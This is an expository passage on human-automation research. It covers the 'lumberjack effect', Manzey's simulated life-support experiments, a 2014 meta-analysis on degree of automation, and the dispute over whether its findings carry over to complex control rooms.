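Researchers also disagree about a related tradeoff, in which more automation improves routine work but leaves people worse off when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. They say a system has a higher "degree of automation" if it takes over later stages of the work, such as choosing and carrying out actions, or does more within a stage.

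The first of Manzey and colleagues' two experiments shows how the effect might arise. Fifty-six students supervised the same simulated life-support system for five 40-minute periods. One group worked by hand throughout. For the other three groups, software helped in the second, third and fourth periods. It gave one group only a diagnosis of each fault, gave another a diagnosis and a list of actions to take, and for the third also carried out the actions once the student agreed. In the last period, all the students worked without help.

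The most automated version gave the best results while it was available. Students who used it identified a fault in an average of 21 seconds, against 28 for the other two versions, and oxygen spent less time outside its safe range. Their reported workload also fell the most. But when the software was removed, students who had used the other two versions controlled the oxygen better than they had in the first period. Those who had used the most automated version, and so had missed three periods of practice at stabilising the system by hand, did slightly worse than they had in the first period. Students in all groups could still diagnose faults.

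At the end of the fourth period, the software gave one wrong diagnosis. Between 36 and 50 per cent of the students in each assisted group accepted it, with no significant difference between the groups. Of the 14 students who worked by hand, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly. More automation made it harder to go back to manual control but did not make people more likely to follow bad advice.

In 2014, a group that included Manzey, Linda Onnasch and Christopher Wickens combined 18 experiments, one of them Manzey's, in a meta-analysis. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and again by how well people did with them. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. With more automation, people tended to do better at routine work (average tau 0.51) but worse after they had to take over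 from the automation (−0.34), which fits the lumberjack effect. Their awareness of the situation also tended to be worse with more automation (−0.29).

The harm seemed to be greatest when the software moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Six experiments compared these two kinds of system. The average for taking over was −0.90, but only two of the six appear to have measured it, and one of those was Manzey's. The meta-analysis also found no sign that better displays reduced the harm, though it had too few experiments to rule this out. But according to slides from NASA, transparency can lessen the problems that highly automated systems cause when they fail.

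Johnson and Bradshaw's objection to levels applies here too, because the meta-analysis depends on saying which of two systems is more automated. The researchers partly avoided this problem because none of the 18 experiments compared a system that did more at an early stage with one that did more at a later stage, which would have required deciding which was more automated. The results therefore give little guidance to a designer choosing between two such systems.

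Most of the experiments used students and simplified tasks. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results would hold in places such as control rooms, where trained staff run complicated equipment. Their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list simulator studies of automation going back to 1997 and describe four studies as steps on a "road to disillusionment". To test this directly, they had expert operators do realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. They did not find the predicted tradeoffs, as they report in Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*.

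Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argued that problems with the simulation, the measures and the results made Jamieson and Skraaning's conclusion too strong. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each of the five criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and remained sceptical.

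The two sides also disagree about what experiments can show. In a response to David Kaber, another automation researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning wrote that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They therefore doubt that rules drawn from laboratory data can predict how people will perform in a real plant. They would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from what they find.

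The evidence on both sides is inconclusive. Students had trouble in experiments, but experts in a control room may have enough practice to take over smoothly even from highly automated systems. Failing to find an effect in one simulator does not rule it out elsewhere. Manzey and colleagues also point out that skills fade over months or years, whereas their students used the software for only a few hours, so the loss could be larger in real plants than in their laboratory.

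Resolving this dispute would not settle whether Miller and Parasuraman are right. The lumberjack effect concerns two parts of competency, performance in routine work and performance after a failure. It can occur even with predictable automation, such as Manzey's most automated software, which always carried out the repair it had announced. Even if Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the effect is absent from complex work, operators there may still have to accept more workload or unpredictability to gain competency.

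The evidence on workload bears more directly on the three-way claim, because Miller and Parasuraman expect an operator to have less to do when she leaves more to the machine. In the meta-analysis, reported workload fell with more automation in 6 of the 12 experiments that measured it, rose in 2 and showed no relation in the other 4. The average tau was only −0.24. Delegating more evidently does not always reduce workload, perhaps because people spend some of the time they save watching the machine. An operator can therefore accept more unpredictability and get little or no reduction in workload.
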